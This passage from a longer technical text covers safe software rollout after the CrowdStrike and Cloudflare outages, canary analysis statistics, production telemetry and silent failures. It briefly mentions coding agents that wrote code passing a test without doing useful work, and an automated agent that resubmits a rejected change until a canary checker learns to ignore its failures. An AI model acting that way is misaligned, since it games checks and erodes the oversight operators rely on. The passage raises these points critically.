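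Cloudflare (2026) declared the programme complete on 1 May, a month after the target, in a second post titled *Code Orange*. The company built a tool called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change and releases it in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback. A program that receives a file it cannot read should now keep the last good one. If it has none, it lets traffic through or blocks it, whichever does less harm for that product. Cloudflare says a repeat of the November change would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system stopped it.

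Cloudflare is describing its own work here, and it says only that "in most cases" internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly. Teams also have to define which pieces of configuration Snapstone should handle, and Cloudflare expects to add more when it finds a dangerous one through a risk review or an incident. This covers only the types of change that somebody has recognised. Before November, the feature file could easily have been left off such a list, because a program produced it from a database and no person edited it.

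Protection against bad input is therefore an important second barrier, because it works without anyone having to predict which upstream change will spoil a file. Both outages would have been much smaller if CrowdStrike's interpreter had rejected a form with too many fields and Cloudflare's program had rejected a file with too many features.

Cloudflare has also turned the lessons into written rules, and AI reviewers check its entire codebase against them. One rule bans the Rust function that stopped the program in November, except in tests and build scripts. When a reviewer finds a possible violation, a person must also review the change. Cloudflare says that if these rules had existed, the changes that caused both outages would have been rejected. This is plausible for the banned function, because a machine can find it by searching. But the people who wrote the rule already knew how the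 November outage had happened, so the rule is little evidence of how well the reviewers would catch a mistake that has not yet caused an outage.

### New rules for security companies

CrowdStrike adopted staged rollout for its data files within weeks. Its *Executive Summary* of 6 August 2024 lists the new deployment rings as completed work. A new form now has to pass a canary test and then each ring in turn, with bake time in between. The company also tests every new form before release, instead of relying on the first test of each type. Customers can choose when and where they receive the files. A hospital could update its office computers a day before the machines on its wards.

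Microsoft (2024) announced in November that it would extend the requirement to other security companies. Partners in its Microsoft Virus Initiative would have to release "all security product updates" gradually, in rings and with monitoring. That wording leaves no obvious exemption for configuration. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) includes these conditions in version 3.0 of the programme, along with a requirement that partners test their incident response.

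In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, says that a company that cannot meet the requirements "can't be a partner" and loses access to the systems that partners use. Security companies have started to document their compliance. WatchGuard's *Microsoft AMDR*, for example, describes the release practices for the company's antivirus products and presents them as evidence that it meets the programme's conditions. Such a description can show that a company releases updates in rings, but someone would have to examine the health checks to find out whether they would stop a file that stopped machines from reporting.

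Microsoft also worked on Quick Machine Recovery, a feature that lets administrators remotely fix Windows machines that cannot start. It planned to give the feature to testers in early 2025. If the feature works as intended, a faulty update of this kind would still crash machines, but far fewer of them would need repair in person.

### Delta's lawsuit

The same update harmed some airlines much more than others. Delta cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, while United cancelled about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta puts its loss at more than $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, citing the lack of a staged rollout as part of its negligence claim. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have said Delta turned down their offers of help.

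In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia let much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike proceed. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Delta may try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent in sending out the defective update, a question the ruling did not decide.

The judge also narrowed the case. Georgia's economic loss rule generally prevents a company from suing for negligence to recover losses that its contract already covers. The judge found Delta's arguments against the rule unpersuasive, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, and noted that both sides were sophisticated businesses that could have written their contract differently. The June 2022 contract limits liability and excludes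 indirect damages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

CrowdStrike has sued Delta in turn, and both suits were still pending in June 2026. That month, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the US Department of Transportation had closed its investigation into how Delta treated its passengers.

CrowdStrike has done better against other plaintiffs, for reasons that have little to do with how it released the file. A federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025 because a federal law on airline deregulation overrode their claims. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) affirmed the judgment in May. In September, Curley (2026) reported in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* that a passenger had since asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The Texas judge also dismissed a suit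 by shareholders, who had accused CrowdStrike of misleading them about its testing. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports his view that corporate mismanagement alone does not justify a multibillion-dollar claim of that kind.

Delta's suit could therefore be the one that tests whether a careful supplier may send an update to everyone at once. But Delta might not recover much even if it wins. CrowdStrike told FOX 5 Atlanta (*Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*) that it expects the contract to cap any remaining claims in the single-digit millions of dollars. If CrowdStrike is right, it would pay at most about 2 percent of Delta's reported loss.

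## Canary analysis: deciding whether the new version is worse

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare now release their data files in stages, but this limits the harm only if something stops a bad file after the first stage. At each stage, the operators or a program use canary analysis to decide whether the canary is really worse than the control group or only looks worse by chance.

### One check, taken apart

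At Meta, a program called Service Health Checker decides whether a new version is worse. KL and colleagues describe each check as a query, a threshold and a rule for when to apply them.

The query specifies a series of measurements and leaves a blank for the machines. The online shop's query might measure the share of checkout requests that end in an error, minute by minute. When a rollout reaches a new step, the program fills the blank with the canary machines, then with the control machines, and gets two series to compare. The engineers who own a service can therefore write one query without knowing whether it will run on a 1 percent canary or a whole region. KL and colleagues call this the most consequential decision in the design, because owners don't have to learn how each of Meta's deployment tools works.

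The threshold can be fixed, such as an error rate below 1 percent, or comparative, limiting how far the canary may differ from the control group. Owners can allow a fraction of measurements to fall outside the limit, so that one bad minute doesn't stop a release. They can also set what happens when measurements are missing, which would have been crucial for CrowdStrike's crashed machines.

The last part of the check sets the phases at which it applies. Some checks make sense only in production, because the test tier gets too little traffic. Others should not run on the smallest canary, because a few hundred requests are too few to support a conclusion.

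### Why a fresh control group beats a fixed limit

Suppose 0.1 percent of the shop's checkouts normally fail and the fixed limit is 1 percent. A new version that raises the rate to 0.5 percent passes, even though five times as many checkouts now fail. A week later, trouble with the carrier's server raises errors on every machine to 1.5 percent, and a harmless release is rejected. Comparing the canary with a control group gets both cases right, because the canary is clearly worse in the first and no different in the second. The comparison also accounts for quiet nights and busy weekends, which an owner would otherwise have to build into the limit by hand.

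Comparing the same machines before and after the release is a weaker substitute for a control group. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measurement. After a Monday release, for example, the comparison might be between a business day and a weekend. Operators sometimes have no choice, because there is no control group when a service runs on a single machine or a rollout has reached every machine.

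The control group should also be newly started. A server that has run for three weeks has full caches and has accumulated memory, while a new canary has done neither, so a canary that leaks memory could appear to use less memory than the old servers for days. *Introducing Kayenta* (Kaul and Phillips) describes the remedy built into Kayenta, an open-source canary analysis tool that Google and Netflix developed together. The operator starts new machines for both the old version and the canary, typically three of each, and compares only those.

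A control group shows only whether the canary is worse than the old version, which may itself be bad. If ten consecutive releases each slow the checkout by 2 percent, every one may pass, and the checkout ends up 22 percent slower. The canary can also harm the control group through something they share, as it did when the shop's two versions wrote prices to one cache. Google therefore advises operators to keep some absolute limits as well.

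### How many requests it takes

Even two identical groups of machines rarely produce the same number of errors. The analysis has to allow for this, and the size of the allowance determines how much traffic it needs. A standard approximation is:

requests in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old version's error rate and p₂ is the new version's. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when the two versions have the same error rate, counting alarms in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

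By the formula, detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent takes about 23,500 requests in each group. The control group would then have about 24 errors and the canary about 47. Chance typically shifts the gap between two such counts by about eight, so a gap of 23 is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.12 percent takes about 431,000 requests in each group.

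These are the waits if the shop handles a million checkouts a day, spread evenly, and gives the canary and the control group equal shares.

| New error rate (old rate 0.1%) | Requests in each group | Wait with a 1% canary | Wait with a 10% canary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | about 160 | 23 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 0.2% | about 23,500 | 2.4 days | 5.6 hours |
| 0.12% | about 431,000 | 43 days | 4.3 days |

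An hour of bake time at 1 percent of traffic gives the canary about 400 checkouts. On average, the old version would fail 0.4 of them and a version twice as bad would fail 0.8. No statistical method can reliably tell the two apart with so few checkouts. An hour is enough, however, to find a version that breaks one checkout in twenty.

Using a fresh control group lengthens the wait, because a small group has chance fluctuations of its own. If the shop compared its canary with the whole remaining fleet, detecting the doubling would take about 16,000 requests in the canary instead of 23,500. Most operators would still do better to accept the longer wait than to compare new machines with old ones.

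The formula also assumes that each request succeeds or fails independently, which is often untrue. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, describe Netflix experiments that deliberately break one part of the service for 1 percent of users and compare them with another 1 percent. A single faulty device that kept retrying could raise one group's error count enough to look like a real difference, so the team had to substantially raise the error threshold for stopping an experiment.

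Operators with many sites can pool their data to detect fainter faults, but by the time they do, the change has reached more machines. *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* (Zhang, 2021) describes Gandalf, a Microsoft system that monitors all of Azure for faults too faint to notice in any one cluster of machines. It runs a quick analysis of the hour before and after each deployment and a slower one that generally covers 30 days. Because many rollouts are under way at once, Gandalf also has to identify which of them caused a fault, and it gives more weight to recent ones.

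### Many metrics, many false alarms

A metric is one kind of measurement, such as error rate, memory use or response time. If a team checks twenty independent metrics and tests each at the 5 percent level, a good release passes all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. The other 64 percent of the time, at least one metric gives a false alarm. Real metrics are often correlated, since a server short of memory is often slow too, so the actual false alarm rate would be lower.

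The shop could test each metric at a stricter level of 0.25 percent. That brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5 percent, but detecting the doubled error rate then takes about 44,700 requests in each group. The shop could also use fewer metrics. Google suggests ranking them by how well they indicate problems users would notice and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. A shorter list helps, but twelve independent metrics tested at the 5 percent level still give a 46 percent chance of a false alarm.

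Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains that Kayenta usually combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. It flags a metric only when a test shows a difference between canary and control with 98 percent confidence, and it ignores small differences. In the simplest case, the score is the percentage of metrics that passed. If the shop set the pass mark at 90, up to two of its twenty metrics could fail without stopping the release. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each metric, the chance of stopping a good release would drop from 64 to about 8 percent. But a real fault that showed in only two metrics would also pass. Owners can guard against this by marking a metric as critical, so that a large enough change in it brings the whole score to zero.

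Noisy measurements can hide real faults. In one of Spinnaker's worked examples, the owner allows responses to become 20 percent slower. The canary is 23 percent slower but still passes because the measurements vary too much to rule out chance. Missing data can also help a canary pass. By default, Kayenta leaves a metric with no data out of the score, though the canary fails if half or more of its metrics have none.

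### Watching continuously

Running an ordinary test every few minutes, and stopping the rollout as soon as it shows a problem, produces far more false alarms than the stated 5 percent. Engineers who have just released a change are inclined to do this because they don't want to wait 2.4 days for a single result.

Even when two versions are equally good, the gap between their error counts fluctuates as requests come in. After 2,000 checkouts the canary may by bad luck have seven errors and the control group none, and after 20,000 the counts may be nearly level again. Checking once, at a time fixed in advance, carries a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first bad result raises that chance, because a single misleading result is enough to stop the rollout. With ten evenly spaced checks the chance is about 19 percent, and it keeps rising with more checks.

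Netflix's developers repeatedly checked results with Kayenta, whose tests are meant to run once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports a simulation of this practice. It covered 100 canary tests in which the two groups were identical, with the analysis repeated after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests set at the 5 percent level raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs. Netflix's sequential test, which is designed for continuous monitoring, raised none.

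The sequential test requires stronger evidence. It estimates, for each group, the share of observations that fall below any given value, and puts a margin of error around the estimate. An ordinary margin is reliable at one moment chosen in advance. The sequential margin is wide enough to hold at every moment of the test at once, so the engineer can look as often as they like. For n observations and an accepted error probability α, the margins are:

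- one look: √[ln(2/α) ÷ 2n]
- unlimited looks: 0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) ÷ n]

With 10,000 observations and α at 5 percent, the ordinary margin is 1.4 percentage points and the sequential margin is 2.8. Because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, halving it takes about four times as much data. The sequential test therefore takes longer to detect small differences, but it can detect a large one within seconds, well before a scheduled analysis would run.

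### Worse for whom?

Many canary tools compare averages, which Lindon and colleagues argue is too narrow. Their example is the delay between pressing play and seeing a film start. Suppose every film takes two seconds to start on the old version. On the new version, nine in ten take 1.5 seconds and the tenth takes 6.5. The average is still two seconds, but one viewer in ten now waits more than three times as long. Those viewers are likely to be people with slow connections, who were already the most inclined to cancel.

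Their test instead uses stochastic order. For every possible delay, it compares the share of films that have started by then. The new version is no worse if its share is at least as large as the old version's at every delay. In the example, it falls behind at three seconds, when all the old version's films have started but only 90 percent of the new version's have. The test raises an alarm as soon as the new version is behind at any delay by more than the margins allow. A developer doesn't have to decide how much worse a ten-second delay is than a five-second one, because a version that passes at every delay is at least as good for anyone who never prefers a longer wait.

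In one Netflix canary, the test detected an increase in the delay after about 65 seconds, with the chance of a false alarm set at 1 percent. At 100 seconds, the estimated increase in the median delay was between 11 and 255 milliseconds.

That measurement covers only films that start. To detect films that never start, Netflix counts successful starts and applies the test to the time between them, because longer gaps mean fewer successes. In a second canary, a bug stopped playback on several devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11.08 seconds. Lindon and colleagues write that the previous method would have taken 30 minutes or longer in both cases.

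Both are successes that the test's developers chose to publish, and the speed depends on Netflix's traffic. The shop's 1 percent canary handles about one checkout every nine seconds, so it would have handled only one or two in 11 seconds. With so little data, the test must run longer, which is a problem for the event-counting method because it assumes that the events' usual rate stays the same during the test. That assumption is reasonable for a minute but not for a test that runs from afternoon into night.

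Confirming that a good version is fine takes much longer than detecting a bad one, so an early stretch without an alarm is weak evidence that a version is fine. Without an extra rule, the test would keep running, because there might always be a difference too small to detect yet. Netflix therefore lets developers set a tolerance and end the test once they can be confident that any difference is smaller than that. By the paper's formulas, with α at 5 percent, a tolerance of five percentage points takes up to about 52,000 observations in each group, and a tolerance of one point takes up to about 1.3 million.

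### Google's yes or no

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's central tool, which at the time evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. Like Meta's, it fills in queries for the canary and the control group, and it needs at least five minutes of data. It returns only a pass or fail, with no measure of confidence, because its developers didn't want every rollout tool to have its own rule for interpreting that measure. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails.

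Such a strict rule could have produced enough false alarms to make the service unusable, so its developers had it learn which checks usually fail when a particular program changes and disregard those failures. This works as long as bad releases are rare. But if an engineer keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually learns to disregard the failures that should block it. An automated agent that resubmits a rejected change until it passes could cause the same problem much faster.

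Davidovič and Beyer report that the service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a formal written review, and that groups that don't use it have noticeably more such reviews. Those groups may differ in other ways, such as being less careful generally. The developers considered measuring the benefit directly by letting some failed releases through, but decided the result would be unclear because the severity of an outage depends on too many other things. The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. No one has published a controlled comparison.

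### What Meta learned from false alarms

Meta's main difficulty was with checks that raised false alarms. Some owners had set thresholds so tight that ordinary fluctuations crossed them. Other checks ran on too few machines, or reacted to faults in services that the owners could not repair. Each false alarm held up a release and the ones queued behind it. Engineers stopped investigating alarms that were usually false, and some asked to delete the check. Engineers at Google similarly disregarded a canary failure and pushed a release that turned out to be broken.

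Checks also go out of date because the services they protect change daily. This will probably happen sooner for a team whose agents merge dozens of changes a day.

Meta began by measuring how good its checks were. Every day, it compares each check's verdict with what happened afterwards, including whether someone retried the change after a rollback. An engineer adjusting a check can run the new version on 30 days of past measurements to see which real incidents it would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised. Meta also improved the default checks that each new service receives. Documentation, a chat channel and regular office hours brought more checks up to an acceptable standard than several quarters of work on dashboards had.

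Over one year, the false positive rate across Meta fell from 12.1 to 2.7 percent. Two senior engineers then classified 500 randomly chosen failures by hand and found that Meta's figure was too low by about half a percentage point. A sample of that size has a margin of error of more than a percentage point, so it supports the large improvement but can't confirm the half-point discrepancy.

KL and colleagues give no figure for missed regressions. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to loosen the thresholds, but looser checks can miss more regressions, and a check that never fails has no false alarms at all. KL and colleagues know this, and Meta estimates what share of real regressions each check catches, but they don't publish the results. The fall to 2.7 percent shows that engineers now have better reason to believe an alarm, but not whether the checks catch more or fewer bad releases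 than before.

### Choosing what to measure

Most service owners at Meta never changed the default check, so it became the most common check in production. The defaults cover processor and memory use, crashes and error rates. CloudKitchens automates more of this by generating dashboards and alerts from the standard measurements each service sends, so a new service has them soon after its first deployment. The dashboards and alerts cover the health of the machine and the program, and how quickly and reliably the service answers calls from other programs. A team that ships unread code can use all of these checks, dashboards and alerts without anyone knowing what the code is for.

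None of it would show whether the shop's customers can buy anything. If the new version hid the payment button from people using a certain browser, there would be no crashes or failed requests, and server load would fall. The shop would notice only if someone had decided to compare completed orders per visitor. Netflix's count of successful starts is similarly valuable because someone at the company decided that the service is working when people can watch films, and made that the measurement to protect. Even at Google, which collects vast amounts of telemetry, Davidovič and Beyer found good health metrics "surprisingly rare".

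Someone must also specify which differences are intended. The shop's delivery-price cache is supposed to eliminate most requests to the carrier, so a check that rejects any difference from the control group would reject the cache even when it works as intended. Davidovič and Beyer describe a similar case where a new version takes twice as long to process each request but does a significantly better job, and the canary analysis service flags it in every location it reaches.

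Choosing these measurements takes much less time than reading the code and requires different knowledge. A shop manager who can't program knows that orders should not fall when a release goes out. A coding agent can suggest metrics and write the queries, but if it has misunderstood the task, it may write a check that the wrong behavior passes, much as agents at StrongDM wrote code that passed a test without doing anything useful. The person who asked for the change is better placed to say what should improve, what must not get worse, and by how much, and should preferably do so before seeing the canary's results.

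## Production telemetry: which errors it shows and which it misses

Once a rollout reaches every machine, no control group remains, and the operators have to judge the live system from its telemetry alone. The three main forms of telemetry are metrics, logs and traces. A failed checkout at the online shop would show up in all three.

### One failed checkout

Suppose a customer presses "Pay". Her request goes to a gateway, which checks that she is signed in, and then to the checkout service, which queries the delivery service for a price. The delivery service has no stored price for her postcode, so it calls the carrier and times out after two seconds. The checkout service returns an error, and the customer sees an apology.

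Programs report metrics at regular intervals. One of the shop's metrics is the number of failed checkouts per minute, which is normally less than one. If the carrier's server is down and the count jumps to 40, engineers can see how many customers are affected and when the failures began, but not who the customers are or why the checkouts failed.

A log is a list of timestamped lines that a program writes at points chosen by a programmer. The delivery service's log might record a carrier timeout at 14:02:07 after 2,000 milliseconds, with the postcode and parcel weight. The gateway's log might record only that the checkout failed, so an engineer reading that log alone would not suspect the carrier.

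A trace links the records of one request across all the services it passes through. Quesma's *Benchmarking OpenTelemetry* (2026) explains that a trace begins when a request arrives and has its own identifier, which every service passes on with its next call. Each service sends the identifier and its timings to a central store. In this example, the trace would show a request lasting 2,060 milliseconds, of which the call to the carrier took 2,000. If one service fails to pass on the identifier, the trace breaks at that point.

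Now suppose the delivery service does have a stored price, but it is last year's. The metric counts a successful checkout, the log records a price found in the cache, and the trace shows a request that took only 60 milliseconds. All three records are accurate and look better than usual, but none of them shows that the price is out of date.

Telemetry reveals a fault only when the records depart from an expectation that someone wrote down. Many expectations are built into operating systems and web servers, such as that a program shouldn't exit unexpectedly and that a failed request should carry an error code. But only the shop itself can supply the rule that a delivery price must match the carrier's current tariff. An engineer reading the logs could spot an outdated price without such a rule, but only if she knew the correct price.

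### Service level indicators and completed purchases

A service level indicator, or SLI, measures how well a service does what its users need, usually as the share of requests that went well. An online shop might count a checkout as good if the customer gets a delivery price within one second. A checkout that times out would then count as bad, but one that shows last year's delivery price within a second would count as good.

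Any service at Meta can have its own service-level indicators (SLIs), and Meta stops a rollout when one of them gets worse. KL and colleagues write that an SLI is sometimes the only reliable signal, because problems don't always show up in processor load and similar symptoms. Meta also identifies each service's critical dependencies and runs their health checks during the rollout, since a change can damage a service that another team owns.

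Business measures, such as completed purchases per visitor, can expose faults that no engineer thought of, because almost anything that stops people buying lowers the number. But they also change with advertising, holidays and the weather, so small faults are hard to see.

They would not expose the outdated delivery price. If the carrier raises its tariff by 50p and nine in ten orders use a stored price, the shop loses £450,000 a day. Purchases would stay level or rise a little, since delivery would be underpriced. The shop would discover the loss when it compared the delivery charges it had collected with the carrier's invoice, perhaps a month later.

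### Six kinds of fault

The table shows what usually happens in a system with ordinary monitoring.

| Fault | Signal | When it appears | Who usually notices first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash | Errors rise, or a machine stops reporting | Within seconds or minutes | An automatic alert |
| Slowness | Response times and timeouts rise | Within minutes, or after hours if memory or a queue fills gradually | An automatic alert if someone set a limit, otherwise users |
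| Wrong but plausible answer | No technical signal; later, complaints or accounts that don't balance | After days or months | Users or the finance department |
| Corrupted data | Often none when the program writes the data; errors or odd values when something reads it | At the next reading, which may be months away | A user, or an engineer restoring a backup |
| Privacy leak | Requests that succeed and look normal | When someone recognises information they shouldn't see | A customer or an outsider |
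| Security hole | None until somebody uses it, then perhaps unusual requests or sign-ins | After an attack, or when someone examines the code | A security researcher or an attacker |

Crashes and slowness are also the faults that canary analysis detects best. Other faults can pass through a rollout and remain until someone happens to look. A team can make some of them easier to detect by adding a check for what the program should do. For example, a program can store a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, and recalculate it regularly to detect damage on the disk. But the checksum will still match if the program calculated the wrong price before storing it.

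### What Microsoft's monitors missed

Large operators watch their live services with monitors, which are rules that run continuously and open an incident report when a measurement crosses a limit. In *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023) examined a year of incidents at 306 Microsoft cloud services and found that monitors had detected 96.7 percent of the incidents.

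That figure overstates how well detection worked. Every monitor alert counts as an incident, and at some services engineers never investigated a large share of these incidents. The database also omits faults that neither a monitor nor a person noticed.

Ganatra and colleagues also studied what monitoring misses by analysing 579 completed repairs to it, each of which followed an incident serious enough for a written review. They labelled some repairs by hand and checked a language model's labels for the rest. In 40 percent of the repairs, the measurements already existed but nobody had set up a monitor for that situation. In another 18 percent, the measurements were missing or inadequate. Faulty alerting rules accounted for 13 percent and monitors with too narrow a scope for 10 percent.

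Of the newly added monitors, 45 percent checked behaviour specific to one service, and 29 percent were general health checks, such as availability and response time. The service-specific checks, which no platform supplies by default, had therefore been missing more often than the general ones, even at services whose engineers had presumably read much of the code. According to Ganatra and colleagues, service owners mostly add such monitors after an incident shows they are needed.

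About 27 percent of the missed incidents led to outages. Incidents that customers reported took on average 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors reported, and about a tenth of them took more than 46 times as long. Part of this difference arises because customers are left to report the incidents that are hard to detect automatically.

Wrong answers are a particular problem for services built on language models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's generative AI services with its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. People rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7 percent of the others. The sample differs from the one in the 2022 data, so the 13.7 percent is not evidence that Microsoft's monitoring had deteriorated.

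Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, which probably explains some of the difference. The type of fault explains more of it. In 14.5 percent of the serious incidents, the service responded without an error but the response was poor, or a content filter let through harmful text or blocked a harmless request. Users often noticed these problems first. One monitor that Chen and colleagues describe raises an alarm when more than 4 percent of calls fail within an hour. It would not detect a model that answers every call with gibberish, and faulty graphics processors have produced gibberish at Microsoft.

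*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a similar division among 36 publicly documented incidents involving AI systems. Nineteen were silent, whereas infrastructure failures were detected within minutes or hours. Because the sample includes only incidents with documented harm, it can't show what share of all AI faults are silent.

### Failures without an error message

Silent failures are also common in ordinary software, including databases and file systems that thousands of companies rely on. Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, randomly sampled bug reports from nine such systems and kept the 747 that described real failures. On average, 39 percent of these were cases in which the system violated a guarantee to users but kept running without reporting an error. The share ranged from 20 percent for the database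 MongoDB to 57 percent for the search engine Elasticsearch.

This is compatible with Microsoft's 96.7 percent because the two studies count different things. Microsoft's database contains many incidents that monitors opened automatically. Lou and colleagues started from bug reports, and an engineer may never file one for a crash that a restart fixes. Their figure still leaves out silent failures that nobody discovered.

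They studied 109 of the failures in detail. In one, the messaging system Kafka reported that it had stored a program's messages and then lost some of them. In another, the file system HDFS put every copy of some data on the same rack of machines, which does no visible harm until that rack fails. HDFS also once ignored a setting that controlled who could open files, but otherwise worked normally. Developers gave 45 percent of the 109 one of the two highest priorities.

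In 87 percent of these cases, the broken promise was in the documentation or in a setting that users had chosen. Many of the promises also had tests. A program therefore has to check each expectation against what the live system is doing, because writing it down for people or testing it on a few examples is not enough.

Developers can build such checks into the software as assertions, which stop the program when a condition that should always hold is false. Many teams remove assertions from the version they release. MongoDB leaves them in, which turns some silent failures into crashes, and it had the lowest share of silent failures in the study. The study covered only nine systems, so other differences between them could also explain that result.

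*Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) turns existing tests into checks that run in production. ZooKeeper, which helps groups of machines coordinate, is supposed to delete certain temporary records after the program that created them disconnects. Its developers had a test that created such a record, disconnected, and confirmed that the record disappeared. In a real failure, ZooKeeper kept some temporary records after the programs that created them had disconnected. The test missed this because the bug depended on rare timing that did not occur in the test setup.

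The researchers' tool replaces the fixed name in a test with any name and works out which operations should trigger the check. The check then runs whenever real users perform those operations. The tool converted 672 tests from four systems. The researchers reproduced 20 silent failures that users had reported, and the checks detected 15 of them, with a median delay of 0.188 seconds. Most of the tests were written before the failures they detected, so the developers had known what to check long before the system failed.

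The shop could build such a check for its delivery prices. For one order in a thousand, it would ask the carrier for the current price and compare it with the stored one. At a million orders a day, that is only a thousand extra requests, or one every 86 seconds, so a new tariff would probably show up within a few minutes. The check takes little programming, but someone first has to realise that carriers change their prices.

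### Nine months of missing sign-ins

The software that collects telemetry can also fail without an error message. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps collects records of how employees sign in to online services and raises an alert when a sign-in looks suspicious. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions*, a code fault kept some sign-in records from reaching Defender from 17 February to 17 November 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on 30 November and notified affected customers on 16 March 2026.

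The missing records affected alerts, the detection of unusual behaviour, and searches by investigators. Microsoft says it never lost the data, which remained available in the sign-in service. But a security team working in Defender had no reason to look there, because a missing record of a suspicious sign-in looks the same as no suspicious sign-in.

Office 365 for IT Pros argues that such a long gap means either that nobody was monitoring the data flow adequately or that someone ignored a warning. Most kinds of records may still have been arriving, in which case an alarm for a complete stop would not have gone off. A check on the daily total might also have missed a loss of, say, 5 percent, because sign-ins vary by more than that from day to day. As with CrowdStrike's crashed machines, the reliable check is to compare the number of records that arrive with the number expected, which here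 is the number of sign-ins at the source.

The same article mentions that earlier in 2026, Microsoft's assistant Copilot revealed the contents of confidential emails despite labels that should have prevented it. A monitor that counts errors would have recorded each answer that leaked this content as a success. Customers reported the leak first, and Microsoft took weeks to acknowledge it.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

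In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium because long waits made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium, so the change was a deliberate trade-off rather than an undetected fault. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

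On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to cut costs when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn as well. The model therefore continued to work without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, and trial use by Anthropic's staff. The company took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

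On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later revealed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

People had reviewed the session change, so it was not unread code, but the case shows how hard it is to detect a decline in quality when the program keeps answering. Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its internal tests did not initially reproduce the problems either. However, discarding reasoning made requests measurably more expensive to process, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. A monitor on the cost of resumed sessions might have caught the bug.

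In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the blogger paddo (2026) concludes that trying a change on 5 percent of users for six hours tells you nothing if the harm appears only in complaints three weeks later. Six hours is too short to detect such harm, but comparing these users' complaints with those from a control group over several weeks could separate a real decline from normal variation in feedback.

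The session bug would still have been hard to detect with this comparison because it affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour. If one session in ten was affected, the average difference between the groups would have been a tenth of the effect on an affected session, and detecting it would have taken roughly a hundred times as many sessions. Comparing only resumed sessions would have avoided this problem, but engineers would have needed to know that idle time mattered. Anthropic has since promised longer trials, broader tests and gradual rollouts for any change that could reduce intelligence.

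### When the coding agent writes the telemetry

The agent that writes the shop's delivery-price cache can also write the cache's logs and alerts. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that many engineering leaders now ask for these in their prompts. The finding comes from a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software.

Suppose the agent assumed that delivery prices never change. It would probably log each use of a cached price and set an alert for when fewer than 90 percent of prices come from the cache. After delivery prices change, the cache still supplies more than 90 percent of the prices the program uses, so the alert does not fire even though cached prices are out of date. The assumption that caused this error also led the agent to monitor how often the cache is used instead of whether its prices are current. Having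 a second agent write the alerts may not help if it works from the same task description and makes the same assumption.

This argument is based on reasoning, not data. Researchers have mainly measured whether agents add telemetry and whether it works, not whether errors in the telemetry coincide with errors in the code.

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in the same open-source projects. Agents changed logging less often than people in 58.4 percent of the projects and more often in 37.7 percent. In a typical project, the difference was about 16 percent. Some of the difference may be because agents usually made smaller changes.

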